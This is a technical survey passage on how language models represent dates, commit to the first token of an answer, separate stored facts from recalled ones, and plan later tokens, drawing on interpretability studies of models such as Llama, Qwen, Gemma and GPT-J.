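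Van Adrichem and colleagues used distributed alignment search, as in the birth-year experiments, and found a fairly clear mechanism for verb tense in OLMo 2 7B. At the last token of the year, a single direction in layers 4 to 22 controls the tense. Replacing the value along this direction in "In 1776, there" with the value from "In 2040, there" should switch the model's next verb from a past form to a present or future one. Swaps along a random direction produced the right tense in 14% of cases, which is the share of pairs that needed no change. The method also failed on a network with random weights.

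In the early layers, the direction responds to any number that looks like a year. A value taken from the 1789 in a sum such as "732 − 1 + 1789 is" gave the expected tense in over 90% of cases at several early layers, but in only 35% at layer 20. The model apparently represents the number first and accounts for its role in the sentence later.

This experiment is better evidence than the paths in *Date Fragments* that models join the pieces of a date. OLMo 2 splits 1776 into 177|6, and the 6 alone doesn't indicate whether the year is in the past. Attention must have brought that information from "177" to the vector at "6". But the tense depends only on whether a year comes before or after the model's present, so the experiment doesn't show whether the vector at "6" contains the exact year.

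Results for direct questions were much less orderly. Van Adrichem and colleagues used four phrasings, including "What is the current year?" and "Date today:", and tried each with ten different sets of examples in front of it. They switched off the attention or MLP outputs at one token across five neighbouring layers and measured the effect on the first token of the answer, such as "202". The tokens and layers that mattered tended to be the same within one phrasing but differed between phrasings. Often the most important token was the first one in the prompt, even when it had nothing to do with time.

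That last result is a reason for caution, because models generally depend heavily on the first position, as Geva and colleagues' knockouts had already shown. Such a large effect could hide a shared mechanism, or the mechanism could have backups that take over when part of it fails. The search covered only one model, and although it found no consistent causal path for direct questions, it doesn't show that none exists.

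Evidence from training also suggests that the current year a model states is separate from the one its verb tenses imply. OLMo 2 acquires the year implied by its tenses from the general text it is trained on first. At that stage, the 1-billion-parameter model's answers to direct questions about the year averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years between phrasings. After instruction training, it answered 2023 every time. When the researchers added 200 to the years in the instruction data, the model's stated year became 2223, but its verb tenses still implied 2022.

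Telling a model the date has a similarly limited effect. The researchers trained a version of the same model to expect the current year in its instructions and then gave it 351 different years. It repeated the given year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. For example, a model told that it is 2058 can state the year correctly and still use the future tense for 2040. Among newer models, Qwen3.5 27B did best, with 100% for the year and 53.3% for tenses. Editing the weights could move either the stated year or the tenses close to the target, but left the other almost unchanged.

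## Names as answers: the role of the first token

The first token of a name usually narrows down the answer much more than the first token of a birth year, which is almost always "1" in models that write digits separately. A model that begins a composer's name with "Moz" can't delete that token, so it will probably go on to write "Mozart" even if the correct answer is Beethoven.

### Where the uncertainty lies

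Researchers measure a model's uncertainty about the next token as entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{v} P(v) \ln P(v)$$

The entropy of a model's next-token prediction is 0 when the model is certain, 0.69 when it is evenly split between two tokens and 2.30 when it is evenly split among ten. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) measured entropy at each token of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to trivia questions. It was highest at the first token and fell sharply afterwards, as expected, since the start of a name rules out most continuations. First-token entropy separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as the average entropy over the whole answer, while entropy at the second and third tokens did much worse. Across the 16 models they tested, first-token entropy predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.83.

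The same pattern appears in longer texts. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, studied responses from three Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B in which annotators had marked false or unsupported passages. Entropy distinguished the first token of such a passage from ordinary text with an AUROC of almost 0.8, but the AUROC for later tokens in the passage was barely above 0.5. A model that has started a false statement therefore continues it about as confidently as a true one. The first-token AUROC varied widely between responses. The tasks also included summarising supplied material, so many of the errors weren't failures to recall a fact.

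When a model answers in a full sentence, the first token of the answer is not the first token of the response. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5 9B answer 500 questions in complete sentences. The highest-entropy token was the first token of the answer in only 20% of cases. Models are also uncertain about wording, so high entropy is a poor guide to where the model chooses its answer.

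### Answers that start the same way

The token "New" can begin either "New York" or "New Delhi". If a model gives "New" a probability of 0.6, that could be 0.55 for New York and 0.05 for New Delhi, or the reverse. Scoring only the first token, as Geva and colleagues did, doesn't distinguish these cases. It can also mark a correct answer wrong, such as "USA" when the expected first token is "United".

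Yeom and colleagues' main result shows how much this can matter. They wanted to know how often a model gives a wrong answer although it considered the right one likely. For each question, they collected the first tokens of every accepted form of the answer, usually 12 to 20 tokens, and added up their probabilities:

$$P_{\text{mass}} = \sum_{v \in S} P(v \mid q)$$

Here $S$ is the set of collected tokens and $q$ is the question. A wrong answer counted as a "commitment failure" if this sum was at least 0.2. In models trained to follow instructions, commitment failures rose from 16% of wrong answers in the smallest models to 47% in Llama 3.1 70B. If this measure is taken at face value, Llama 3.1 70B had the right answer available in nearly half of its errors.

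But in about 80% of commitment failures, the model wrote one of the collected tokens and then continued with something else, such as Adam Levine instead of Adam Smith. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of "Adam" may have reflected Adam Levine all along. Llama 3.1 70B gave 1,659 wrong answers, of which 780 were commitment failures. Only 170 of those failures, about 10% of all its errors, began with a token outside the collected set. In the smallest models, the corresponding share was about 3%.

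Some answers marked wrong may also have been right. Yeom and colleagues graded by string matching, and Llama 3.1 70B scored 44.7% on a mixture of two question sets, TriviaQA and NQ-Open. Sok and colleagues, largely the same team, used another language model as the judge, and Llama 3.1 70B scored 90.9% on TriviaQA and 54.0% on NQ-Open. Differences in prompts may explain some of the gap, but string matching probably rejected many correct answers because their wording wasn't on the list of accepted answers.

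Yeom and colleagues report contradictory figures for sentence-long answers. For wrong responses, they give the average probability of the right answer's first tokens as 0.77 in the main text but describe it as close to zero in an appendix. Their evidence is therefore useful mainly for short answers.

### Supplying the first token

If models often go wrong at the first token, giving them the right one should correct many errors. Sok and colleagues tested this with a method they call First-Token Cueing. They compare it to the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which people can't produce a word they know but often can after hearing its first sound. They don't claim that the mechanism is the same.

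They first let the model answer each question with greedy decoding. They then started the model's response with the first token of the reference answer and let it write the rest. The 16 open models came from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and had between 270 million and 72 billion parameters, so none is close to the leading systems of 2026. The main results cover about 12,000 English questions whose answers have at least two tokens, because the first token of a one-token answer is the whole answer. Even when given the whole answer, the models sometimes kept writing, as when Llama 3.1 8B continued "Cow" to "Cowpox".

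| Model | Errors without the cue | Errors corrected by the cue | Right answers spoiled by the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 10,875 of 11,593 | 21.6% | 37.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5,936 of 12,253 | 48.6% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,058 of 12,253 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4,006 of 12,411 | 44.5% | 4.8% |

The first two rows show the lowest and highest shares of corrected errors. For 13 of the 16 models, the share was between 40% and 50%. Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected about the same proportion of them. On NQ-Open, the cue raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 53.9% to 70.0%.

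The judge is unlikely to have inflated these gains. Its labels matched an author's on 93% of 200 responses, and 13 of the 14 disagreements were correct answers it marked wrong. In five of those, the model gave only the year, such as "1776" when the reference was 1776-07-04.

Sok and colleagues also tried longer cues. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first token alone corrected more errors than all longer cues combined. Some errors persisted even when the cue was the entire answer, including 19% of those made by Llama 3.1 70B. These can't be failures of recall, so either the model added something that made the answer wrong or the judge rejected a correct answer.

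The cue worked best when the model had already ranked the right token highly. These figures are averages over the 16 models:

| Rank of the right first token | Share of errors | Corrected by the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% | 5.5% |
| 2 to 5 | 21.6% | 65.5% |
| 6 to 50 | 30.0% | 50.7% |
| 51 to 1,000 | 27.4% | 37.5% |
| Below 1,000 | 13.6% | 30.3% |

The first row also shows how misleading first-token scoring can be. On average, 7.4% of errors began with the reference answer's first token, so a test that checked only that token would have counted them as correct. In Yeom and colleagues' data for Llama 3.1 70B, at least 37% of errors began with an accepted token. This share is probably higher because their sets of accepted tokens were larger and their grading was stricter.

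Sok and colleagues next asked whether the cue merely selects from the model's existing candidate answers. They defined the candidates as the most probable first tokens, taking as many as needed to reach a total probability of 95%. They completed every candidate and counted a question as solved if any completion was right. This gives an upper limit on the accuracy that choosing among the candidates could achieve.

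| Model | Right start among the candidates? | Errors | Corrected by the cue | Solved by the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | 2,004 (43%) | 54.0% | 63.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | 2,624 (57%) | 40.4% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | yes | 1,265 (41%) | 49.6% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no | 1,793 (59%) | 44.6% | 22.6% |

When the candidates included the reference start, the cue did slightly worse than the best candidate, presumably because another accepted form of the answer was easier for the model to finish. When the reference start was missing, the best candidate still corrected about a quarter of the errors, perhaps also through other accepted forms. But the cue corrected far more of these errors, so it led the models to answers they would rarely have reached from their own likely starts.

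### Languages and scripts

The cue also improved all 16 models' accuracy on translations of the same questions in each of seven languages, though the gains varied widely. The table shows results for two models with different tokenisers, again for answers of at least two tokens. Length is the average number of characters in the first token.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B: length | Llama 3.1 8B: gain in points | Qwen2.5 7B: length | Qwen2.5 7B: gain in points |
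|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.14 | 23.8 | 2.64 | 23.1 |
| Spanish | 2.88 | 26.7 | 2.39 | 21.5 |
| Chinese | 1.62 | 18.2 | 1.31 | 13.7 |
| Japanese | 1.79 | 19.5 | 1.39 | 11.2 |
| Korean | 1.63 | 18.8 | 1.13 | 7.3 |
| Russian | 1.78 | 15.7 | 1.25 | 6.0 |
| Arabic | 1.99 | 16.8 | 1.70 | 5.2 |

In the five languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, first tokens are shorter and answers take more tokens, so a first-token cue reveals less of the answer. With Qwen's tokeniser, the first token of 88% of the Russian answers is a single character. Sok and colleagues suggest that one Cyrillic letter narrows down the answer much less than one Chinese character or Korean syllable.

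Length is only part of the explanation. Qwen's first tokens are longer in Arabic than in the other four non-Latin languages, yet Arabic has the smallest gain. Qwen2.5 7B also answered fewer Arabic questions correctly without the cue, so it may have learned fewer of the answers in that language, or be worse at completing them.

### Does the token give the answer away?

Sok and colleagues discuss an objection raised by the effect of length, which is that the cue might correct errors by making the answer easier to guess rather than by helping the model recall it. For example, someone who doesn't know where the 1900 Olympics took place could guess Paris after hearing that the city starts with P.

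Several of their tests rule out simpler explanations for why supplying the first token helps, but not the possibility that it gives the answer away. A random first token lowered accuracy by 22.7 points on average. A plausible but wrong token, the model's most probable alternative to the reference token, lowered it by 7 to 15 points in the two Llama models. A neutral opening, "Given the question, my answer is:", made almost no difference. The benefit therefore depends on having the right token, which is also the only one that could give the answer away.

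A better test looks at how many answers share a first token. If the cue works by giving the answer away, it should help most when only one answer in the question set starts with that token. Sok and colleagues compared the cue with the best of the model's own candidates, on questions where the candidates didn't include the right start. The cue's lead was about 8 points in both Llama models when the first token was unique, 14 to 16 points when 2 to 5 answers shared it, and 10 to 15 points when 6 to 20 did. The lead nearly disappeared when more than 20 answers shared the token.

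This is evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but a token that many answers share can still identify one of them when combined with the question. For example, "San" begins many names, but few of them are capitals of Central American countries. Sok and colleagues counted matches across each question set, which doesn't show how many of those answers would fit a particular question.

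### The crossed-cue control

To separate recall from guessing more directly, Sok and colleagues compared the correct first token of an answer with an incorrect one that should be about equally informative. Suppose one question asks for the host city of the 1900 Olympics (Paris) and another asks for that of 1908 (London). The researchers pair each question with the first token of "Paris" and, separately, with the first token of "London", so the model writes four continuations. If the token only narrows down the guess, the model should continue the 1900 answer as confidently after the start of "London" as after the start of "Paris". If the model has stored the fact, it should be more confident after the start of "Paris".

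The researchers used only questions for which the right start was not among the model's candidates. A language model sorted the answers into seven types, such as person, location and date, and the researchers paired questions of the same type within each question set. Neither question's correct first token could begin an accepted answer to the other. They chose pairs in which the model gave the two starts similar probabilities, and for the main result they kept questions where these differed by a factor of at most 2.7. Because each token is right for one question and wrong for the other, the design also cancels out the effect of tokens that are easy to continue whatever the question, such as "Leon", which leads to "Leonardo".

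The researchers measured confidence by the average entropy of the continuation, where lower entropy means higher confidence. The last three columns give the share of exact matches with an accepted answer.

| Model | Questions | More confident after the right start | Right answers without a cue | Right answers, more confident continuation | Right answers with the right cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
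| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,332 | 66.7% | 15.3% | 25.3% | 30.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,485 | 65.0% | 26.9% | 29.5% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2,845 | 64.2% | 11.6% | 25.3% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1,760 | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.8% | 34.2% |

Either token made the models abandon their original answer on most questions, at similar rates. But all four models continued more confidently after the right token in 60% to 67% of cases, clearly more than the 50% expected if the two tokens were equivalent.

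The table also shows that this preference is strongest on questions where the model could finish the answer, as one would expect if it had stored those facts. With the right cue, Llama 3.1 8B answered 30.1% of the questions correctly. Choosing the more confident of the two continuations gave 25.3%. The wrong cue almost never produced a right answer, so the model must have been more confident after the right cue in about 84% of the questions that cue solved. For the questions it did not solve, the figure was only about 59%. The other three models show a similar gap.

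The pairs may still differ in ways that matter. Even if both answers are people, one question may be about a Russian novelist and the other about a Brazilian footballer. A model that has stored only that the answer is Russian may be less confident after the start of a Brazilian name. Matching the starts by probability only reduces this problem, because a first token of two or three letters may give little indication of nationality. Using finer types, such as city or country, lowered Llama 3.1 8B's preference only slightly, from 72.2% to 68.8% of pairs. These figures are higher because they combine both questions in a pair. Finer types still allow differences in region, period and topic, and nobody checked the labels by hand.

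A preference for the right start over a matched wrong one is therefore good evidence that the model has some relevant knowledge, but it doesn't prove that the model has stored the exact fact. The evidence is weakest for dates, where the model prefers the right start in 64.2% of pairs, compared with 80.9% for answers labelled as works.

A model that can complete an answer from the right first character can't necessarily find that character by itself. Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer each question 36 times, starting each answer with the most probable token for a different letter (A to Z) or digit (0 to 9). At least one of the 36 answers was right for 64.2% of the questions. But when the researchers used the model's own probabilities to choose among the answers, accuracy rose only from 50.0% to 52.2%. On questions where the model's original first character was wrong, the continuation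 from the right character had lower entropy than one from a typical alternative 82.7% of the time, but lower entropy than the one from the model's original choice only 39.9% of the time.

That search used ordinary first tokens rather than bare letters because accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points when the researchers supplied only the first letter as a separate token. In one case, the model changed George Carlin to Gore Vidal, apparently because the tokeniser normally splits "Gore" after the "G" but keeps "George" together.

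### Stored facts and recalled facts

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) studied how storing facts differs from recalling them in much larger commercial models. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

They count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in its original context. The model receives the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and either completes the sentence or answers a question about it. More than half of its gradable responses must be right on at least one of these two tasks. They count a fact as known only if, without that text, the model passes the same threshold on each of four questions. Two ask for the object (the club where Oasis played its first gig) and two ask for the subject (the band that played its first gig there).

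By these definitions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% without writing out their reasoning first. With reasoning, models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

The definitions make some gap likely even if recall is no harder than reproduction. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each task would pass at least one of the two encoding tasks 99% of the time, but all four recall questions only 66% of the time. In practice, results for the same fact tend to be correlated, so this effect can't account for the whole gap. The reversed questions also provide evidence that doesn't depend on the definitions. Models did worse on them than on direct questions when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could choose it from a list. At least some reversal failures therefore come from difficulty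 producing the answer, although models trained on invented biographies may never have formed the reverse link at all.

To connect their results to this work, Sok and colleagues give Llama 3.1 8B and 70B 16 attempts at each question with written reasoning. For the 8B model, at least one attempt was right for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all errors. For the 70B model, the figures were 62% and 47%. They treat a right answer as a sign that the model had stored the fact. Calderon and colleagues exclude reasoning from their own test of storage because a model can also reason its way to an answer from other facts. The cue and the repeated attempts would also both tend to produce the right answer when it is easy to guess, whether or not the model had stored the fact.

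Both studies still support the broader point that a wrong answer is weak evidence of missing knowledge. Calderon and colleagues' results extend this point to much larger models, but don't show at which token recall fails. Sok and colleagues locate many failures at the first token, but only in smaller open models.

### Probability divided among spellings

A wrong answer can also score highest because the right one can start in several ways. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described this problem for multiple-choice questions. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When the answer options included "U.S. of A." instead, "Canada" scored higher, because GPT-3 had given most of the probability to more common names for the United States that were not among the options.

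Under greedy decoding, the competition takes place at the first token. Yeom and colleagues give an example in which the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral:

| First token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Saint | 0.244 |
| C | 0.131 |
| St | 0.115 |
| Other accepted starts | 0.011 |
| All accepted starts together | 0.501 |
| Mos (as in Moscow) | 0.312 |

Together, the accepted starts are clearly more probable than "Mos", but greedy decoding compares individual tokens, so it picks "Mos". The reverse can happen with years, where several candidates share a first token and their probabilities add up. This example has the same weakness as the New York case, because "Saint" and "St" also begin the names of many other places, and some of the 0.501 may belong to those places.

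Such cases seem to be rare in large models trained to follow instructions. Yeom and colleagues examined errors in which the right answer had a probability of at least 0.2 but the model started with a token outside the set of accepted first tokens. In Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, a single spelling typically accounted for at least 99% of the right answer's probability, and the wrong token was typically about 1.5 times as probable as all the accepted first tokens combined. Adding up the probabilities of the spellings before choosing would have corrected only 2.4% of these errors in Llama (about 4 of 170) and 1.8% in Qwen (about 2 of 114). In the versions without instruction training, it would have corrected 5.7% and 6.7%.

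In their abstract, they nevertheless claim that divided probability distinguishes wrong answers from right ones with similar support. The main comparison behind this claim used Qwen3.5 9B. The most probable accepted token had an average probability of 0.26 in the errors and 0.78 in the right answers. But the totals over all spellings were almost the same, at about 0.26 and 0.79. The errors occurred because the right answer had much less probability overall, not because the model had divided that probability among spellings.

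Instruction training seems to have a larger effect. In these errors, the average probability of the top-ranked wrong token rose with model size, from 0.31 to 0.57 in the instruction-trained Qwen models and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the instruction-trained Llama models. Without instruction training, it stayed around 0.3 in most models. The larger instruction-trained models therefore give a higher probability to the first token they choose, including when it is wrong.

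## Later answer tokens: planned ahead or recalled step by step

Suppose a tokeniser splits San Francisco into San|Francisco, and a model has just written "San" after "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the city of". San Diego and San Antonio begin with the same token, so the model still needs information about the bridge to finish the name. It may have worked out the whole name at "of", before writing "San", so that attention heads only have to copy the rest from that position. Or it may recall the city again at "San", using attention heads that read again from the end of "Golden Gate Bridge".

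The model would write the same answer either way, so researchers have to look inside it to tell which method it uses. If the model plans ahead, the vectors at "of" must contain information about "Francisco", but finding that information there wouldn't show that the model uses it. A stronger test would use two prompts whose answers share a first token, such as this one and a prompt about Balboa Park, which is in San Diego. With "San" already written, a researcher would replace the vectors at "of" with those from the other prompt. If the model now writes "Diego", it gets the rest of the name from the vectors at "of". To test whether it gets the rest from the bridge's name, the researcher would replace the vectors at the end of that name and hold those at "of" fixed. Studies have run parts of this test, mostly on ordinary text, poems and lists.

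### Several tokens from one vector

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, measured how much a single vector in GPT-J reveals about tokens beyond the next one. For example, GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City", and they tried to predict "York" from the vector at "in".

Their simplest method is a linear map trained to predict the later token. Their best method moves the vector into the last position of an unrelated prompt, which never mentions Madison Square Garden, and lets GPT-J continue from there. Ordinary sentences worked poorly as prompts, so they trained a prompt of ten artificial token vectors to bring out the information.

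With this learned prompt, they predicted GPT-J's token after next correctly more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a bigram baseline, which predicts each token from the one before it. The best results came from the middle layers, whereas the next token is easiest to read at the last layer. For names of several tokens, accuracy was 44% for the token after next, 42% for the one after that and 37% one step further on. Accuracy for the token after next also rose with the model's confidence, from 26% where confidence was below 30% to 95% where it was above 90%.

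These figures overstate what the vector contains by itself. When the learned prompt predicts "York", it receives the token "New" as well as the vector from "in". GPT-J can often continue a name from its first token alone, and does so much better than a bigram table. A fairer baseline would use the same learned prompt with an uninformative vector. The linear maps use only the vector, and they were right about 25% of the time at layer 14, where the learned prompt did best. Pal and colleagues also tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which probably made the later tokens easier to predict too.

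The experiment shows that a model can sometimes finish an answer without access to the subject. When the layer 25 vector at "from" in "Marty McFly from" is placed in a new prompt, GPT-J produces "Back to the Future", even though the new prompt doesn't contain Marty McFly's name and the attention heads therefore can't retrieve information from it. But in the original prompt the name is still available, and GPT-J may well use it.

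The test provides little evidence about dates. Accuracy fell to 33.3% when the last token of the original text was a number, but the test included only about 24 such cases.

### Preparation or by-product

A vector could contain information about later tokens even if the model hasn't learned to prepare it. To rank "New" first, GPT-J probably has to identify New York as the answer, and that information is then available when it predicts "York". Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call such by-products "breadcrumbs". They contrast them with "pre-caching", in which the model computes something for the sake of a later token even though it doesn't help with the current one.

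For example, if a tokeniser splits a birth year into digits, the model can write the first digit, "1", with almost no information about when the person was born. Any information about the last digit already present at that point would therefore be more likely to come from pre-caching.

Wu and colleagues separate the two by changing how a model learns. In ordinary training, an error at one token also adjusts the computation at earlier positions, because the later position reads their vectors. If $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as the model uses them at position $i$, the total gradient is

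$$\nabla \ell = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The terms with $j > i$ reward the model for preparing information at position $i$ that helps at position $j$. Wu and colleagues' "myopic" training leaves these terms out. The model can still read earlier vectors, but it learns to compute each one only to predict the token right after it. If the myopic model does much worse than an ordinarily trained one, pre-caching must be important for the task.

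The first test used an artificial task that a small transformer can hardly solve without pre-caching. At each position, a two-layer model receives a random number and a switch. If the switch is off, the model repeats the number, and if it is on, the model must output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers $x$. Computing a number's sine doesn't help the model with its output at that number's own position, but computing all ten sines only once the switch is on is too much work for the one remaining layer.

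With the switch on 30% of the time, the loss was 0.003 after ordinary training and 1.03 after myopic training. Always answering zero would give a loss of 1.26. The ordinary model learned to compute the sines in advance even when the switch was on only 1% of the time and each sine had about a 10% chance of ever being needed.

On real text, the difference was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 design, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on sequences of 64 tokens:

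| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No information from earlier positions | 5.33 |

The gap of 0.12 means that the myopic model typically gave the correct token a probability about 11% lower. It still got 94% of the benefit that the ordinary model gets from earlier text. So at this model size, most of the useful information from earlier positions is a by-product of predicting the next token at those positions.

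The gap grew with size in the Pythia models, which ranged from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues don't consider it negligible in the largest. However, they started from models that had already had ordinary training, so the larger ones may have had more to unlearn. Even the largest is much smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so the small gap in GPT-2 is a poor guide to the gap in those systems.

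An average over all tokens may also hide pre-caching in the few places where it matters, which could include the enrichment of a landmark's name. At the end of "Space Needle", knowing that the tower is in Seattle hardly helps to predict a next word such as "is", but it helps a great deal to predict the city's name if that comes later in the sentence.

### Tasks that reward looking ahead

How far ahead a model computes seems to depend on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on two artificial tasks. They compressed all of a model's vectors for the prompt into one of a limited number of codes, and did the same for the final vector at each later token. They calculated the mutual information between the codes, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

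When the models continued strings from an artificial grammar, the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In the other task, the prompt listed the connections in a network and the model had to write a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. The mutual information stayed high along this path. On paths with two intermediate points, it was higher for the second point than for the first, as if the model worked backwards from the goal.

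Each prompt contained two correct paths and a decoy, with no intermediate points in common. After ordinary training, the encoding of the prompt shared 7.6 times as much information with the correct path the model did not write as with the decoy. On longer paths, which the model found only 60% of the time, the ratio fell to 1.45. So the model can partly work out several complete answers before it starts to write one.

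Ustaomeroglu and colleagues don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning, and mutual information can't show that the model uses what it has computed. The task also differs from recalling a fact because the prompt contains every connection in the answer. Training the models to predict several tokens at once made no consistent difference. This slightly weakens the case that such training would fix the recall of birth years, though these tasks didn't test that.

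Rhyming poems are a more natural case, and researchers have tested them by altering the supposed plan. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, they found active features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit". The model ended the line with "rabbit", but when they suppressed the "rabbit" features, it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and in 70% of cases the line ended with that word. The model changed the earlier words in the line to suit the new ending, so the intervention did more than replace the last token.

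In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the same thing in open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the vector at the line break, on average eight tokens before the model writes it. In the largest model of each family, these probes did clearly better than probes at the positions that followed. But on general text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequency.

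They then used activation patching to test whether the models use this information. They took a vector from a poem with a different rhyme and put it either at the last word of the first line or at the line break:

- In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, changing the vector at the last word usually changed the rhyme. Changing the one at the line break had almost no effect at any layer, although the probes could read the rhyme there.
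- In Gemma 3 27B, the vector at the last word mattered only up to about layer 30. After that, the one at the line break took over. At layer 33, replacing it produced the new rhyme 63% of the time.

Ma and Rui traced the change in Gemma to five attention heads. When they altered only what those heads copied from the last word to the line break, Gemma produced the new rhyme 57% of the time.

The last word of the first line acts much like the subject of a fact, since it determines what the answer can be. Gemma copies the information forward before it starts writing. Qwen and Llama seem to go back to that word, as one would expect if a model recalled "Francisco" from the name of the bridge. But the patching results come from only five pairs of prompts, and the 95% interval for the 63% figure runs from 48% to 78%. Ma and Rui also counted any word with the new rhyme as a success, so Gemma may have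 carried forward a sound and chosen the word later.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard, under which something counts as a plan only if it causes both a later word and the earlier words that make that word possible. Some models meet this standard in simple cases. For example, they choose "an" over "a" because they already represent "accountant", and removing the features for "accountant" changes the article. In rhyming couplets, models often identify a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

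The first token of a name resembles "an" in this example. If a model writes "San" because it already represents San Francisco, it has planned one token ahead in this strict sense. This is much less demanding than planning a line of verse, so it may be common even in models that don't plan their rhymes. *What's the plan?* applies simpler tests to many models and extends them from rhymes to question answering. Steering a model, which means adding a vector to its internal state, could change its later answer to a question, such as "whale". This is closer to factual recall, but it concerns when a model settles on an answer rather than how it completes a name of several tokens.

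### Lists: promote every answer, then suppress the old ones

A request for three French cities needs an answer several tokens long, and the model has to recall something new at each step. Yan and Jia (2025) used such requests in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* to study later steps directly. They asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor, and kept only lists in which all three answers were correct. This left about 120 of 168 lists per model for countries, but only 9% to 14% for artists and actors, partly because the grading required an exact match.

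At each step, the models raise the logits of all three cities, including those already on the list, and then lower the logits of the listed ones a few layers later. The example below uses invented logits, and the model subtracts 4 from the logit of each city it has already written. The percentages are softmax probabilities over these three cities.

| City | Logit after promotion | Step 1 | Step 2, after Paris | Step 3, after Paris and Lyon |
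|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 9.0 | 9.0 (60%) | 5.0 (3%) | 5.0 (7%) |
| Lyon | 8.2 | 8.2 (27%) | 8.2 (65%) | 4.2 (3%) |
| Marseille | 7.5 | 7.5 (13%) | 7.5 (32%) | 7.5 (89%) |

In the real models, promotion also becomes stronger from one step to the next.

Yan and Jia used causal tracing to find out which words the models rely on. They added noise either to the subject or to the earlier answers, then restored individual attention or MLP outputs. Where restoring an output had the most effect, it raised the probability of the next answer by about 0.55 in both cases. The later steps therefore still depend on the subject, "France", about as much as on the earlier answer, "Paris".

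This doesn't show what the model does with those words. For attention, Yan and Jia introduced a method called Token Lens, which applies the logit lens to only the part of a layer's attention output that comes from chosen tokens. If $S$ is the set of chosen tokens, that part is

$$a_S = \sum_{h} W_h \sum_{j \in S} p_{h,j}\, v_{h,j}$$

where $p_{h,j}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to token $j$, $v_{h,j}$ is the information it takes from that token, and $W_h$ converts the result into the format of the residual stream. Multiplying $a_S$ by the unembedding matrix, after the usual rescaling, shows which answers these tokens push up or down. With $S$ set to the tokens of "Paris", for example, a negative logit for "Paris" means that attending to the earlier answer helps to prevent a repetition.

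MLP layers can't read other positions, so Token Lens doesn't apply to them, and Yan and Jia used attention knockout instead. They blocked the final position from attending to chosen tokens in every layer and compared the logits in the MLP outputs before and after. If the MLP outputs give "Lyon" a lower logit when the final position can't attend to "France", the MLP layers were using "France" to promote "Lyon".

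The two methods together give this sequence at the final position, in models with 32 layers:

1. In the middle layers, attention brings in the subject. It mostly raises the score of "France" itself rather than of French cities.
2. From the middle layers onwards, MLP layers use this to promote all the answers.
3. From about layer 28, attention to the earlier answers lowers their scores, and the MLP layers lower them further. The subject's own score also falls, since "France" is not a city.

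The first two stages resemble Lv and colleagues' account of how GPT-2 small recalls capitals. For cities, the attention layers promoted answers directly to some extent, but they did so much less for songs and films.

Most of this evidence supports recall at each step. A model that had planned the list Paris, Lyon, Marseille before starting would not need to promote Paris again at the second step. The knockout results also show that the final position still gets useful information directly from the subject. Causal tracing alone can't establish that, because noise in "France" also affects the vectors at every later position, including "Paris".

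One result points the other way, since the earlier answers not only suppress themselves but also help the MLP layers promote new ones, though less than the subject does. Yan and Jia suggest that the model reuses work from earlier steps. For example, when it produced Paris, it had already promoted Lyon and Marseille, and some of that information, which Wu and colleagues would call breadcrumbs, may still be available at the earlier positions.

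It is hard to say how much each route contributes. Yan and Jia measured changes in the logits of MLP outputs, but not whether the model still completed the list after the knockout. Suppression and promotion also overlap, since the heads that often do one tend to do the other. The study includes only correct lists, so it doesn't explain why models sometimes repeat an item or add a wrong one.

### From list items to pieces of a name

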